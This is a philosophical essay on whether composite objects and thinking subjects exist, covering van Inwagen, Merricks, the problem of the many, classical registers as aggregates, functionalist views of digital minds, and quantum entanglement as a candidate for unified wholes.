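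Nolan (2010), in *Metaphysical Language, Ordinary Language and Peter van Inwagen's Material Beings*, points out that a brain is not an organism either, and van Inwagen accepts that "one's brain does not exist." But van Inwagen denies that he contradicts what people ordinarily say. On Nolan's reading, he distinguishes strict from loose speech. "There are two chairs in my office" is loosely true if particles in the office are arranged in the right way, even though strictly there are no chairs. On the strict view, a living body really is one thing, while a chair is only described as one.

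Why not go all the way to nihilism, and say that a living body is also many simples that we describe as one? Van Inwagen's reason is thought. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A person thinks, and so exists.
2. Many simples can hold up a plate together, but they cannot think together.
3. A person is not a simple.
4. So a person is a composite object, and some simples compose it.

Van Inwagen can attribute anything we would say a table does to simples acting together. He holds that thinking is different because it requires a single thing that thinks. James said something close to this about his twelve men, but he believed that atoms never compose anything, so he could not conclude that the thinker is made of them.

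The argument gives stronger support to the claim that some composites exist than to the claim that life produces them. An oak is alive but, as far as anyone knows, does not think, and human thinking seems to depend far more on what neurons do than on digestion or growth. Van Inwagen concludes that life unites parts into an object partly because he assumes that people are whole living animals. A philosopher who thought that people were brains could use the same argument to conclude that a different relation does so. Van Inwagen's answer also implies that a computer cannot be a subject, however it works, because there is no such object as a computer.

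Van Inwagen's answer matches the common feeling that a living body is more truly one thing than a table is. But an organism exists because of what its simples do, so it has ontological unity without being fundamental. Someone who agrees that thinking needs a single thinker can therefore accept that the thinker is a composite that depends on its parts. The strict view needs a further argument, which van Inwagen does not give.

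### Could simples think together?

The second step is the most important in van Inwagen's argument. Sider asks what would be wrong with saying that a person's thinking consists in an arrangement of particles. We may be certain that thinking is going on, and aware of it in an especially direct way, but the arrangement might just be especially easy to be aware of. He adds that someone who believes mental facts are irreducible has no reason to prefer a single thinker either, since there could be irreducible mental *relations* among many particles instead of irreducible mental properties of one thing.

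When soldiers besiege a castle, many of them jointly carry out one siege. No soldier besieges the castle alone, and no further object called "the army" is needed to do it. The nihilist suggests that many particles likewise jointly have one experience. James's example does not count against this, because each of his men has only a thought of his own, whereas the nihilist's particles have no thoughts of their own and stand in whatever relation thinking requires.

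The proposal rejects the first premise of the argument from unity, that a subject is one individual. Phenomenal unity, which is supposed to support that premise, establishes only that there is one experience. Sider considers whether van Inwagen's conviction comes from how simultaneous experiences seem to belong to one episode and one subject, and says it is unclear why states of many particles could not also account for this. The siege example shows that the step from one experience to one owner, though natural, is not valid in general.

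Treating the mental relation as fundamental raises a technical difficulty. A relation such as "between" always holds among the same number of things, but a brain constantly gains and loses particles, so the mental relation would have no fixed number of places. Sider mentions this as a possible obstacle to treating emergent properties, which are something over and above the properties of the parts, as relations among simples. Caves answers in *Emergence for Nihilists* that some simples can have such a property collectively, without there being a whole that has it. "They besiege the castle" makes sense however many soldiers there are, and a fundamental "they are in pain" could work the same way.

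Brenner, in *Mereological Nihilism and Personal Ontology*, is also sympathetic to nihilism, but he finds the collective reply unsatisfying. Sider uses it to explain how there could be thinking even if, strictly, there are no people, and Brenner thinks many of us are right to doubt that we do not exist. He would rather say that a person is some stuff, an arrangement of simples, or a simple soul, none of which is a composite object. Brenner answers the complaint that hardly any philosophers now believe in souls by arguing that each popular objection to souls has a counterpart against composite objects. Souls are extra entities on top of bodies, just as wholes are extra entities on top of their parts. Believers in souls need laws that connect souls with brains, and believers in wholes likewise need principles that connect a whole's weight and position with those of its parts. Physical causes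 seem to leave nothing for a soul to cause, and the simples in a baseball seem to leave nothing for the baseball to cause.

Brenner does not endorse all of these objections, and some of the parallels may be weaker than others. Still, they make it harder to dismiss a simple subject as extravagant while taking tables for granted. They do not make the siege model less coherent, but the model lacks something every physical theory of the subject needs, an account of which relation among particles amounts to thinking.

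### Earning a place by causing something

Merricks decides which composite objects exist by looking at what they cause. Suppose a baseball breaks a window. Its atoms, acting together, are enough to break it. The ball is not one of those atoms or an additional cause working alongside them. It also doesn't cause the atoms to break the window, and isn't a means by which they break it. So if there is a ball, it only duplicates what its atoms already do. Merricks thinks we should not believe in such duplication throughout nature unless something forces us to. He concludes that there are no baseballs, statues or planets.

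Merricks makes an exception for conscious beings because he thinks that they cause things by being conscious and that their atoms do not settle whether they are conscious. To support the second claim, he considers all the atoms in your body except those in your left index finger. They do not compose a conscious being, because then there would be two conscious beings in your chair. If the finger were annihilated and the other atoms stayed exactly as they were, those atoms would compose you, and you would be conscious. They would have gone from not composing a conscious being to composing one, with no change in the atoms or the relations among them. Merricks also assumes that being conscious is intrinsic, meaning that it depends only on the conscious thing itself. He infers that the atoms and their relations do not determine whether there is consciousness.

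Dorr (2002), in *Merricks on the existence of human organisms*, finds several problems with Merricks's argument. The example shows at most that the arrangement of some atoms *sometimes* fails to settle whether they compose a conscious being, but Merricks needs it to fail every time. Being conscious may also not be intrinsic. If it depends partly on what a thing is attached to, as Theodore Sider suggests, then it is no mystery that removing the finger makes a difference. Finally, Dorr argues that Merricks's premises have the incredible consequence that there could be a world microphysically identical to ours in which your atoms apart from the finger compose a conscious being while the finger is still attached.

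Even if Merricks were right that atoms do not fix consciousness, it would not follow that conscious beings make a causal difference. Physicists study particles in unusual laboratory conditions and infer that particles behave the same way inside the Sun and in a cup of coffee. Dorr sees no reason to make an exception for particles inside conscious beings, since nobody has found that an atom behaves differently in a person. He also considers someone who steps on a scale that reads 75 kilograms. The person's atoms together are enough to produce the reading. If the person's own weight also causes it, people cause what their atoms already cause, just as baseballs would. If it does not, and people cause things only through their mental properties, it is hard to explain how anyone can see them.

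The objection from physics seems the most serious, because it concerns something experiments could reveal. Merricks needs conscious wholes to have effects that the laws for their atoms leave out, and so far there is no sign of any. His test is still useful, because a whole that passed it would do something that its parts, acting together, do not do, which van Inwagen does not require of an organism. Passing the test would also be better evidence of a fundamental individual than the feeling that thinking needs a single thinker.

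### Billions of brains

The missing finger is a mild form of the problem of the many, a puzzle that Peter Unger introduced in 1980. A cloud has no sharp edge. Suppose that thirty droplets at its edge could each equally well count as in or out. There are then 2³⁰, or more than a billion, slightly different collections of droplets, all about equally good candidates for being a cloud. Unless something selects one of them, there are either more than a billion clouds in that spot or none.

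In *The Mental Problems of the Many* (2004), Unger applies the puzzle about how many clouds there are to brains, where it matters more. A brain and the same brain without one neuron both seem able to think, since losing a neuron does not make anyone unconscious. If both exist and both think, there are two thinkers, and by the same reasoning there are billions.

Segal, in *Materialism and Mental Manyism*, sets the argument out in steps, which in a simplified form are:

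1. If a person is a material thing, certain particles compose that person.
2. In that case very many other collections, which differ from it by only a few particles, also compose objects.
3. Since the person is conscious, those objects are conscious too.
4. So there are very many conscious beings wherever we thought there was one.

Segal finds the conclusion absurd and rejects the assumption that people are material. He reports the philosopher Jonathan Simon's point that, if the conclusion were true, a surgeon choosing between two otherwise similar patients who need a kidney should pick the one with the larger surface area, because that saves more conscious beings. A single bungee jump would also risk millions of lives so that millions of beings could enjoy the thrill.

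A universalist has to accept the second step, because all the collections compose something. Van Inwagen can reject it, since on his view only the particles whose activity constitutes the life compose anything. He holds, for example, that a strontium atom lodged in someone's tissues is not part of that person. But a sugar molecule just crossing the wall of the gut seems neither clearly caught up in the life nor clearly outside it. Van Inwagen accepts that parthood can be indefinite, and he defends a logic with three truth values in the last chapters of his book. A nihilist who believes in collective thinking has no surplus objects to explain, but must still say which collections of simples are having the thought, since billions of overlapping collections are about equally well arranged for thinking.

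Others attack the third step by appealing to vagueness, a popular solution for trees and clouds. The word "tree" can be made precise in many ways, and on each of them exactly one of the overlapping candidates is a tree. So it is true that there is exactly one tree, even though nothing settles which candidate it is. Segal argues that this solution does not carry over to minds. Where a tree ends may depend partly on how we use the word "tree", but whether something feels pain does not seem to depend on how anyone uses the word "conscious". Someone who thinks "I am in pain" also seems to be thinking about one definite thing.

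Maximality, the idea that no conscious thing is part of a larger conscious thing, would exclude the brain minus one neuron, because it is part of the whole brain. But this leaves exactly one thinker only if there is a definite largest candidate. Either there is an exact point at which one more particle disqualifies a candidate, or it is indefinite which candidate is the largest, and the original problem returns.

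Roelofs accepts the conclusion, arguing in *No Such Thing as Too Many Minds* that billions of overlapping minds are no worse than billions of overlapping objects. Lewis suggested that in ordinary life we count things that overlap almost completely as one, and Roelofs says the same about minds when the kidney is at stake. Segal replies that once we ask the question, it is overwhelmingly plausible that morality counts each distinct subject. Roelofs's position seems more convincing if overlapping subjects can share an experience, as he proposed in his answer to James. The billions of candidates would then share one pain, and the surgeon would have only that pain to relieve. If each had its own pain, Segal's reply would be hard to reject.

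On the strict view, a fundamental individual's boundary does not depend on how we describe things. But Unger noticed that adding a self distinct from the brain does not by itself determine how many selves there are. Billions of overlapping brains might all support the same self, or each might support its own. Believers in simple selves therefore need a law that gives one self per head. If the fundamental individual is instead a physical whole, physics must determine which particles belong to it.

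### Does experience have an exact edge?

Lewis used vagueness to argue against views on which parts sometimes make up a whole and sometimes do not. A similar argument applies directly to experience. A brain forms gradually in an embryo and breaks down gradually in dying, so there are borderline cases of an organised, working brain. If experience is nothing more than such organisation, there should also be borderline cases of experience, in which it is neither true nor false that anything is being felt.

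Simon denies that there could be a borderline case of consciousness. A light can be bright or dim, but if it shines at all, it is on. Similarly, a drowsy or confused experience is still definitely an experience. "Pain" may be vague, since a sensation can be somewhere between a pain and a tickle, but that sensation is also an experience. Simon also argues that when a word is vague, we can describe its borderline cases. If a man is borderline bald, we can describe his scalp and understand why "bald" neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to. We have no comparable description of a state between some experience and none.

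Mitchell Porter, who has proposed that the self is a quantum state in the brain, thinks there is always an exact fact about *what* a person is experiencing, not only about whether there is any experience. A description such as "this neuron is firing" covers a huge number of slightly different physical states, and no exact line separates them from the states in which the neuron is not firing. He concludes that an experience must correspond to something in physics that is exact in itself.

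Even if experience has an exact edge, it doesn't follow that a subject is fundamental. A brain's particles presumably have some exact physical state at each moment, whatever words we use for it, and a law of nature could make experience begin when some quantity in that state passes an exact value. That value would look arbitrary, but so would the cut-offs in many alternative views. Brenner observes that if souls exist, and their existence cannot be vague, there was a first soul at some definite point in a very gradual evolutionary history. Anyone who thinks that particles compose something in only some arrangements faces a similar cut-off. A fundamental quantum whole would also have to appear in a growing brain at an exact moment.

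Experience may also be vague. Our failure to imagine a borderline case is weak evidence that none exists, for the reason Schwitzgebel and Nelson gave about counting subjects. Simon's point about descriptions is harder to answer because it does not rely on imagination. But a description of a borderline case might have to mention the state of the brain, and nobody yet knows which facts about a brain determine whether there is experience. Similarly, people who had never connected heat with moving molecules could not have described a borderline case of melting in molecular terms. Simon could answer that we know what experience is from having it, and can see that it is all or nothing without a theory of the brain. The vagueness argument therefore depends on how far we can trust introspection about this.

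A defender of the strict view who relies on exactness must also find a physical candidate that is exact enough. A living body is not, because at any moment some molecules are neither clearly inside nor clearly outside it.

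## A register of classical bits: why it is called an aggregate

A computer register is a row of memory cells, each holding one bit, a 0 or a 1. Its boundary is clearer than a living body's, because an engineer can say exactly how many cells it has. Arvan and Maley, in *Panpsychism and AI Consciousness*, give a typical example in which a circuit element holds a 1 at five volts and a 0 at zero volts. Nine such elements can store the number 436, which is 110110100 in binary. The main memory of most computers instead uses tiny capacitors, each either charged or uncharged.

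To describe the state of a register of *n* bits completely, it is enough to list the values in its cells:

(*b*₁, *b*₂, …, *bₙ*), where each *bᵢ* is 0 or 1.

A register of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible states but is in only one at a time, and *n* separate facts, one for each cell, determine which. The order of the cells matters because in the binary number 110110100, for example, the first 1 stands for 256 and the last 1 stands for 4. Ernest Nagel would still have called the register a sum, because anyone who knows each cell's value and the order of the cells knows the whole state.

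Correlations between bits do not change this. Suppose someone tosses a coin, sets two bits to 1 for heads or to 0 for tails, and leaves without telling anyone the result. For everyone else, the pair is 00 with probability ½ and 11 with probability ½. Two independent bits with even odds would also come out as 01 or 10 half the time, so the probabilities for the pair do not follow from the probabilities for each bit. Reading one bit also reveals the other at once, even if they are in different countries. This can look like a state that belongs only to the pair. But the pair was 00 or 11 all along, and reading a bit changes only what the reader knows. For any number of bits, the probabilities have the form

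P(*b*₁, …, *bₙ*) = Σₓ *p*(*x*) δ(*b*₁, *x*₁) … δ(*bₙ*, *xₙ*),

where each *x* is one definite list of values, *p*(*x*) is its probability, and δ(*b*, *x*) is 1 if *b* = *x* and 0 otherwise. However complicated the correlations are, the formula is only a weighted list of ways the separate cells could be. Entangled qubits differ in exactly this respect, because even complete knowledge of an entangled pair can leave each qubit without a definite state of its own.

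### A pattern that moves through cells that do not

The cells of a computer can also affect one another, and interaction might seem to make them more than a list. The standard example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970. It takes place on a grid of cells that are either live or dead, and all the cells update together. A dead cell becomes live if exactly three of its eight neighbours are live. A live cell stays live if two or three of its neighbours are live, and otherwise it dies. Under these rules, a pattern of five live cells called a glider changes as follows:

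```
start      step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

In the first step, the top cell dies because it has only one live neighbour, and a cell in the bottom row becomes live because it has three. After four steps the original shape has returned, one cell further down and one further right. Only one of the five cells that were live at the start is live at that point. On an otherwise empty grid, the shape will keep shifting this way forever, although no cell ever moves.

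The idea of a glider is useful because it lets someone predict that the shape will be 100 cells further along the diagonal after 400 steps, without working out any of the steps. But the rule for single cells gives the same prediction and also covers collisions. The glider fails the test Merricks applied to baseballs, because it causes nothing that its cells do not already cause.

In *Fixed Buckets Can't (Phenomenally) Bind*, Gómez-Emilsson concludes from such cases that if a system has fixed units and each update has a fixed, limited reach, any larger unity in it depends on an observer. He allows that the true unit in the Game of Life may be more than one cell, since a cell's next state depends on the three-by-three block around it, but such a block is still far too small to contain an experience. Interaction between units does not make them one thing, because two gears that mesh are still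 two gears. If contact did fuse them, a third gear touching the second would presumably join them too, and soon the whole machine would be one thing.

Gómez-Emilsson is right about what is fundamental in the Game of Life, since Conway stipulated the cells and the rule and everything else follows from them. But this does not mean that larger patterns depend on an observer, since a glider would cross the grid even if nobody were looking. The glider could be a real thing that depends on its cells, as van Inwagen thinks an organism is a real thing that depends on its particles. To conclude from the glider that no pattern of cells is a subject, one must already assume that a subject has to be fundamental.

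For contrast, Gómez-Emilsson describes a network of nodes joined by one-way arrows, in which larger units, called groups, form and dissolve. Nodes belong to the same group if the arrows lead from each of them to every other. Each group goes through internal steps until it settles into a single state, and the rest of the network receives only that result. The arrows then rearrange and new groups form. Groups can be any size, and the arrows determine their boundaries. Yet this network also starts with given nodes, and a group is a pattern of arrows among them. The main difference between a group and a glider is the stipulation that a group acts on the rest of the network as one. Gómez-Emilsson leaves open which physical systems, if any, behave like this.

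A commenter objected that an ordinary cellular automaton, a grid of cells like the Game of Life, could compute everything this network does. Gómez-Emilsson replied that the automaton would have to halt the rest of its grid while a large group settled, and store the unfinished results somewhere. He added that evolution would have no reason to favour anything so wasteful, and that the groups would have boundaries only for someone who knew which steps to ignore. The waste is a good reason to doubt that such an emulation would evolve, but it does not show that an emulation someone had built would lack unity. To show that, Gómez-Emilsson has to rely on the disputed claim that no boundary made of smaller units is real.

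### Two routes to having several things in mind at once

An essay in the Foundational Questions Institute's 2025 competition, *How Quantum is Life?*, reaches a similar conclusion from the laws of classical physics. Someone reading a sentence has several words in mind at once. The essay considers two ways classical physics might explain this and argues that both fail.

On the first route, the underlying physical events happen one after another and only seem simultaneous. Neurons might fire in a loop, for example, with each adding a little information to the experience. According to the essay, this would require the present to depend directly on several past moments, and the fundamental classical laws do not work that way. They have the general form

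d*s*/d*t* = F(*s*(*t*)),

where *s*(*t*) is the complete state at time *t*, including velocities. What happened two minutes ago affects the present only through all the moments in between. Physicists do use equations with a longer memory, but only as simplifications that leave out microscopic detail.

On the second route, the contents are present at the same time in different places, as when a group of neurons fires in synchrony. But every classical influence travels from one place to a neighbouring one and takes time to arrive, so at any instant no part of the brain has received what the other parts hold at that instant. The essay concludes that classical neural networks cannot have complex experiences and looks for an explanation in quantum physics.

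The point about the first route excludes less than it seems to. In a shift register, every bit moves along one cell at each tick and a new bit enters at the end. After eight ticks, an eight-cell register holds eight bits that arrived at different times, although each state depends directly only on the previous tick. The present can therefore contain traces of many past moments. These traces are in different cells, which leads back to the second route. But perhaps an experience does not have to exist at an instant. An orchestra's performance lasts many minutes, even though each state of the players leads only to the next, and an experience might similarly take a fraction of a second. We cannot tell from a law that connects each moment to the next whether a process spread over several moments can be an experience.

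The second route fails only if a unified experience requires instantaneous exchange. *Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness* (Bennett, 2026) shows that there are two weaker requirements. The first is that each of the experience's contents occurs at some point within a short window of time, even if they are never all present together. The second is that they are all present together at some instant in the window. Bennett adopts the second and adds that the places involved must be able to exchange signals during the window. If the window lasts θ and signals travel no faster than *v*, two places that exchange signals directly can be at most *v*θ/2 apart, since a signal has to go there and back. If everything communicates through a central hub, the whole system can be up to *v*θ across, which is 20 centimetres for a window of 20 milliseconds and signals at 10 metres per second.

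Bennett's limit applies only if both of his requirements are correct. A classical system could meet them, however, and the essay does not show that unity needs anything faster. A shift register easily meets the requirement of a common instant, because all its bits are present between clock ticks. Nobody would call the register a single experience for that reason, so unity must also depend on some further relation, which need not be instantaneous exchange.

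Entanglement does not provide instantaneous exchange either, because entangled particles cannot be used to send a message faster than light. The FQxI essay acknowledges this difficulty. One of its proposals is that an entangled system is a single entity, so its information does not have to travel between parts. This removes the need for fast exchange, but it requires many contents to belong to a single state spread over space.

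Classical physics has spread-out states of a kind. Suppose that a weak spring connects two identical pendulums, and let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be their small displacements. The combinations

*q*₊ = *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *q*₋ = *x*₁ − *x*₂

each oscillate at their own frequency, independently of each other, and neither is located at one pendulum. But the displacements and velocities of the two pendulums determine both combinations, so the pair has no state beyond the states of its members. A classical field fills all of space, and apart from the exceptions in gauge theory its values at each point likewise fix the whole. Gómez-Emilsson accordingly denies that a continuous field is any more unified than a grid of cells.

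Still, a whole might be more fundamental than its parts even if they determine it, as Schaffer's circle might be more fundamental than its semicircles. One could say that the field is the basic object and its values at different points are only aspects of it. The essay concedes in a note that Einstein's spacetime might similarly count as a single entity, but objects that this would be an arbitrary addition to the classical model and far from the logic gates people have in mind when they imagine a conscious computer. The first objection is weak, because treating an entangled system as one entity is also a disputed interpretation, not part of the equations. The second is stronger, because if the field or spacetime were a single fundamental individual, there would be one for the whole universe, not one for each register.

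### Would a digital mind be scrambled?

Arvan and Maley use a version of panpsychism to argue against digital minds. They assume that the experiential qualities of very small physical things make up human experience, and that those qualities go with physical magnitudes such as charge. They also argue that the brain and experience are both analog, by which they mean that one magnitude represents another by growing and shrinking with it. When a sound gets louder, neurons in the inner ear fire faster, and the sound we experience gets louder too.

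A binary number does not work like this. Changing 0111 to 1000 raises the number from seven to eight but reduces the number of cells at the higher voltage from three to one. Using ten voltages for the digits 0 to 9 would not help either. In the number 828, the first 8 stands for eight hundred and the last for eight, but the two cells are at the same voltage.

Arvan and Maley imagine, for illustration, that five volts carries an experience of red and zero volts an experience of green, and that a computer represents a shade of blue by the string 10101011111. If the computer stores the digits in different places at the same time, the result is a cluster of red and green, and if it processes them one after another in the same place, red and green flash on and off. Neither gives an experience of blue. They conclude that a digital machine could behave just like a person while its experience, if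 it had any, was like static on an old television. A code would match physical magnitudes with the right qualities only by chance.

Arvan and Maley's conclusion is conditional, since they do not claim to have proved panpsychism or to know that brains are analog in the relevant way. It also concerns how a machine represents things more than whether it has separate parts. They count a fuel gauge with separate segments as analog because more segments light up when there is more fuel. A register that stored brightness as a number of 1s, with 11110000 for four and 11111000 for five, would also be analog in this sense, although its cells would be ordinary bits. Conversely, a row of analog voltages would still be made of separate things. Arvan and Maley do not try to solve the combination problem, so even if a machine had all the right magnitudes, it would remain an open question how those magnitudes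 could make up one experience.

### Neurons are separate too

Functionalists reject the question of whether bits can fuse, because they think a mind is an organisation. Schwitzgebel explains in *AI and Consciousness* (2026) that, for functionalists, a state is pain because of its causal role. Tissue damage tends to cause it, and it tends to cause avoidance, protection and distress. If creatures without neurons could feel pain, as his imaginary aliens suggest, it is hard to see why silicon should make a difference.

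On this view, it does not matter that the cells are separate. The candidate for consciousness is the whole running machine, whose states cause one another in the right way. This causal organisation has to be real, but it does not have to be fundamental. A register that holds one moment of a brain simulation does nothing with it, so nobody has to claim that the register is conscious because of its bits.

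Functionalists can also apply the glider argument to the brain. Neurons are separate cells, and most communicate across narrow gaps. Each responds to the influences that reach it, and its signals take time to travel. If separate elements that interact locally can never form a subject, then a brain, as neuroscientists usually describe it, is not a subject either. Someone who rejects a conscious computer for this reason must find something in the brain that the usual description leaves out. Gómez-Emilsson accepts this and regards the search as an open empirical question. Until someone finds it, functionalists can reasonably say that the brain, the subject we know best, counts against the principle that such elements can never form one.

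They can also explain why experience seems unified without looking for an undivided thing. Just as nine cells can store one number, many neurons might together represent one scene. The contents could belong together because of how the system compares them, remembers them and uses them to guide action.

This explanation nearly equates phenomenal unity with access unity, and Sperling's letter experiments suggest that one can occur without the other. A functionalist who accepts this would need to find a better functional relation. Those who believe zombies are possible will object that no functional relation could guarantee experience. But this objection also applies to any arrangement of neurons, and it does not show that what is missing is a single fundamental individual.

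Schwitzgebel has similar doubts about counting subjects in minds unlike ours. An octopus, or an AI with a different design, might have only partly unified cognition. He argues that neither introspection nor the concept of consciousness rules out its experience being only partly unified too.

### Do functionalists need unified parts?

Even if a mind is an organisation, something has to have that organisation. Derek Shiller, who is sympathetic to functionalism, asks whether a computer has it in the right way. We can divide a physical system into parts, and decide what counts as a state of each part, in very many ways. Without limits on how we do this, we could interpret almost anything as having the organisation of a brain. In one of Shiller's examples, trillions of neurons fire in apparently random patterns, and a spreadsheet gives rules for reinterpreting each one so that together they match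 a human brain step by step. The spreadsheet has no effect on the neurons, so it seems wrong that they would be conscious just because someone could write it.

As a remedy, Shiller (2023), in *Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness*, proposes that the parts of a functional organisation need integrity. They should hold together as things in their own right, apart from the roles they play. Dung and Kersten (2024), in *Implementing artificial consciousness*, present a later version with three requirements. The parts must be fairly directly related to the underlying matter, play their roles through their own causal powers, and persist over time.

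Shiller thinks that the parts of a neural network on an ordinary computer do badly on all three. Nothing in memory marks where one number ends and the next begins, or whether the bits represent a number, text or the address of another cell. That depends on how a program elsewhere uses them. He compares a brain to an army, whose condition we can partly judge from satellite pictures, and a computer to a corporation, whose condition depends on contracts and accounts. A biological neuron also stimulates its neighbours directly, whereas an artificial neuron's activity stays in memory until a processor reads it and writes a new value. That value may go into different cells, so no piece of matter serves as that neuron for long.

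Shiller imagines a machine that takes in a frozen brain, dismantles it, and builds a new frozen brain in the state the old one would have reached a moment later. The new brain then goes back into the machine. The series goes through all the states of a thinking brain, but no brain in it ever does anything. Shiller's intuition is that the series would not be conscious, and he points out that a computer running a neural network also turns one set of inert values into another. He claims only that this is plausible, and he is unsure how much several of his constraints matter.

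Dung and Kersten respond to Shiller with a dilemma for anyone who thinks the right computation is enough for consciousness. If Shiller's requirements apply to all computation, then ordinary laptops do not compute, which is absurd. If they apply only to the computations involved in consciousness, they seem arbitrary, since computation was supposed to be enough. Dung and Kersten add that the intuition about strange cases might simply show that computation is not enough. A functionalist can accept that last point and still hold that laptops compute. Consciousness might depend on a more demanding kind of causal organisation, in which the parts act on one another directly. That would still be functionalism, but functionalists could no longer assume that the right program is enough.

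Shiller's requirements also differ from those of the strict view. He requires the parts to be unified, but not the whole, so a neuron qualifies even though it consists of molecules. A computer might also qualify without any entanglement if it had lasting physical units that acted directly on one another. Dung and Kersten quote his idea that the parts must "possess some independent existence metaphysically prior to playing their roles." In the kind of entangled whole that defenders of the strict view favour, the parts have no definite states of their own and may depend on the whole. If Shiller is right, functionalists have reason to want the parts to be more independent, which is the opposite of what defenders of the strict view have reason to want.

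### The bit and the matter that stores it

The word "bit" can refer to an abstract value or to the physical thing that stores it. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) describes a device with two inputs and one output. The output is five volts if both inputs are at five volts, and zero otherwise. If five volts means 1, the device computes AND, because it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. If zero volts means 1, the same device with the same voltages computes OR, because it outputs 1 when at least one input is 1. An experience presumably should not depend on which reading someone chooses, so a theory that assigns experience to the device needs to appeal to its physical behaviour or to a less arbitrary description of its organisation.

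A bit, as an abstract value, could not feel anything, either alone or together with other bits. The same is true of a qubit described abstractly. The claim that a register is an aggregate must therefore be about the physical machine. In some theories, whether a system is conscious depends on its hardware rather than the program it runs. Proponents of integrated information theory, for example, hold that conventional computers are not conscious whatever they compute.

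Although a memory chip's bits are classical, its electrons obey quantum mechanics, and some may be entangled. If entangled particles form a fundamental individual, the chip could contain such individuals even though its bits form only a list. They would be poor candidates for the computer's mind, however, because engineers design each memory cell to hold the same bit across a huge number of microscopic states. An entangled group of electrons could therefore change a great deal without changing the stored bit.

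## Two entangled qubits: a state that the parts do not have

A qubit is a quantum system with two levels, such as the spin of an electron, which a measurement along any chosen direction finds either up or down. Physicists label the levels |0⟩ and |1⟩. A bit has to be 0 or 1, but a qubit can also be in a superposition,

α|0⟩ + β|1⟩,

where α and β are complex numbers and |α|² + |β|² = 1. Someone who measures whether the qubit is 0 or 1 gets 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|².

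It is tempting to see unity in this already, because a qubit in a superposition seems to have two values at once. But one qubit was one thing to begin with, and putting several qubits into superpositions does not join them. If two qubits are each in the state (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2, their joint state is

½(|00⟩ + |01⟩ + |10⟩ + |11⟩),

where |01⟩ means that the first qubit is 0 and the second is 1. This has four terms, but it is just the two separate states multiplied together, which makes it a product state. An entangled state is one that no such multiplication can give. For two qubits there is a simple test: *a*|00⟩ + *b*|01⟩ + *c*|10⟩ + *d*|11⟩ is a product state exactly when *ad* = *bc*. In the state above, both sides equal ¼. In (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, *ad* is ½ and *bc* is 0, so this state is entangled.

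Danko Georgiev, who identifies the mind with quantum states of the brain, accepts that superposition is not enough. Georgiev (2021), in *Quantum Information in Neural Systems*, models two electrons in a magnetic field. If each electron responds only to the field, a product state remains a product state forever, however well each electron preserves its own superposition. The electrons become entangled only if their spins also act on each other. In the simplest case, a pair that starts as |01⟩ is later in the state

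cos(ω*t*)|01⟩ − *i* sin(ω*t*)|10⟩,

where ω measures the strength of the interaction. The entanglement grows until ω*t* = π/4, then shrinks, and at ω*t* = π/2 the electrons are in a product state again, with their spins exchanged.

### A definite whole with indefinite parts

Suppose that two qubits are in the state

Φ⁺ = (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2.

If someone measures both, the results are 00 half the time and 11 half the time, just like two bits that someone has set with one toss of a coin. The difference shows up in their entropy, which is the uncertainty that remains under the most favourable measurement:

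S = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*,

where the *pᵢ* are the probabilities of the possible results. For the pair, there is a measurement with a certain result, namely one that checks whether the pair is in the state Φ⁺. The pair's entropy is therefore 0. For either qubit alone, every possible measurement has two equally likely results, so its entropy is 1 bit, the most a qubit can have.

| | First alone | Second alone | Both together |
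|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent random bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Two perfectly correlated random bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Two qubits in the state Φ⁺ | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

A pair of classical bits is always at least as uncertain as either bit alone, because anyone who knows the state of the pair knows both bits. The entangled pair, however, is less uncertain than either of its qubits. Physicists assign each qubit a "reduced state", which gives the probabilities for measurements on that qubit alone, but the two reduced states do not determine the state of the pair.

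John Bell proved in 1964 that if nothing done to one qubit affects the other, the results cannot be explained by each qubit secretly having definite values, as the coin-tossed bits do. In a game that illustrates this, two players in separate rooms each receive a random bit and reply with a bit of their own. They win if their replies differ when both received a 1, and if their replies match in all other cases. They can win at most 75% of the time if they share only classical bits, but about 85% of the time if they share an entangled pair and let the bit they receive decide which measurement to make. A theory can still give the particles hidden properties, as David Bohm's does, but what happens to one particle then depends instantly on what happens to the other, at any distance.

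### The same parts in different wholes

Changing a plus to a minus gives a different entangled state:

Φ⁻ = (|00⟩ − |11⟩)/√2.

No measurement on either qubit alone can distinguish Φ⁻ from Φ⁺, because in both states it gives each of its two possible results with probability ½. Measuring whether each qubit is 0 or 1 cannot distinguish them either, since the two qubits' results match in both states. But if someone measures both spins sideways, the results always match in Φ⁺ and always differ in Φ⁻. The two states therefore differ as wholes, even though the state of each part is the same in both. Someone with access to only the first qubit can turn one state into the other by reversing the sign of its |1⟩, but nobody could detect the change without comparing results from both qubits.

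As qubits are added, the whole can vary in many more ways that the parts do not show. Describing the state of one qubit takes two real numbers. (The complex numbers α and β contain four, but the condition on their sizes removes one, and the overall phase, which has no observable effect, removes another.) A product state of ten qubits therefore takes 20. A general state of ten qubits has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 complex coefficients, which contain 2,048 real numbers, and removing the same two leaves 2,046. The physicists Gambini and Pullin (2025), in *Self-consciousness and personal identity in quantum panprotopsychism*, see this exponential growth as a sign that entangled wholes have many properties that do not come from their parts.

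The growth in the number of parameters does not by itself show that the qubits form one object. A probability distribution over ten classical bits takes 1,023 numbers in general and only ten if the bits are independent, yet nobody thinks that ten coins become one object because someone's uncertainty about them is complicated. The 2,046 numbers are evidence of unity only if they describe the actual state of a single set of qubits rather than someone's expectations about it.

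Some entangled wholes are not made up of entangled pairs. Three qubits can be in the state (|000⟩ + |111⟩)/√2. Discarding any one of them leaves the other two correlated like the coin-tossed bits, but no longer entangled. *A taxonomy for the mereology of entangled quantum systems* (Näger and Strobach, 2021) contrasts such cases with three people standing in an equilateral triangle, which depends only on the distance between each pair.

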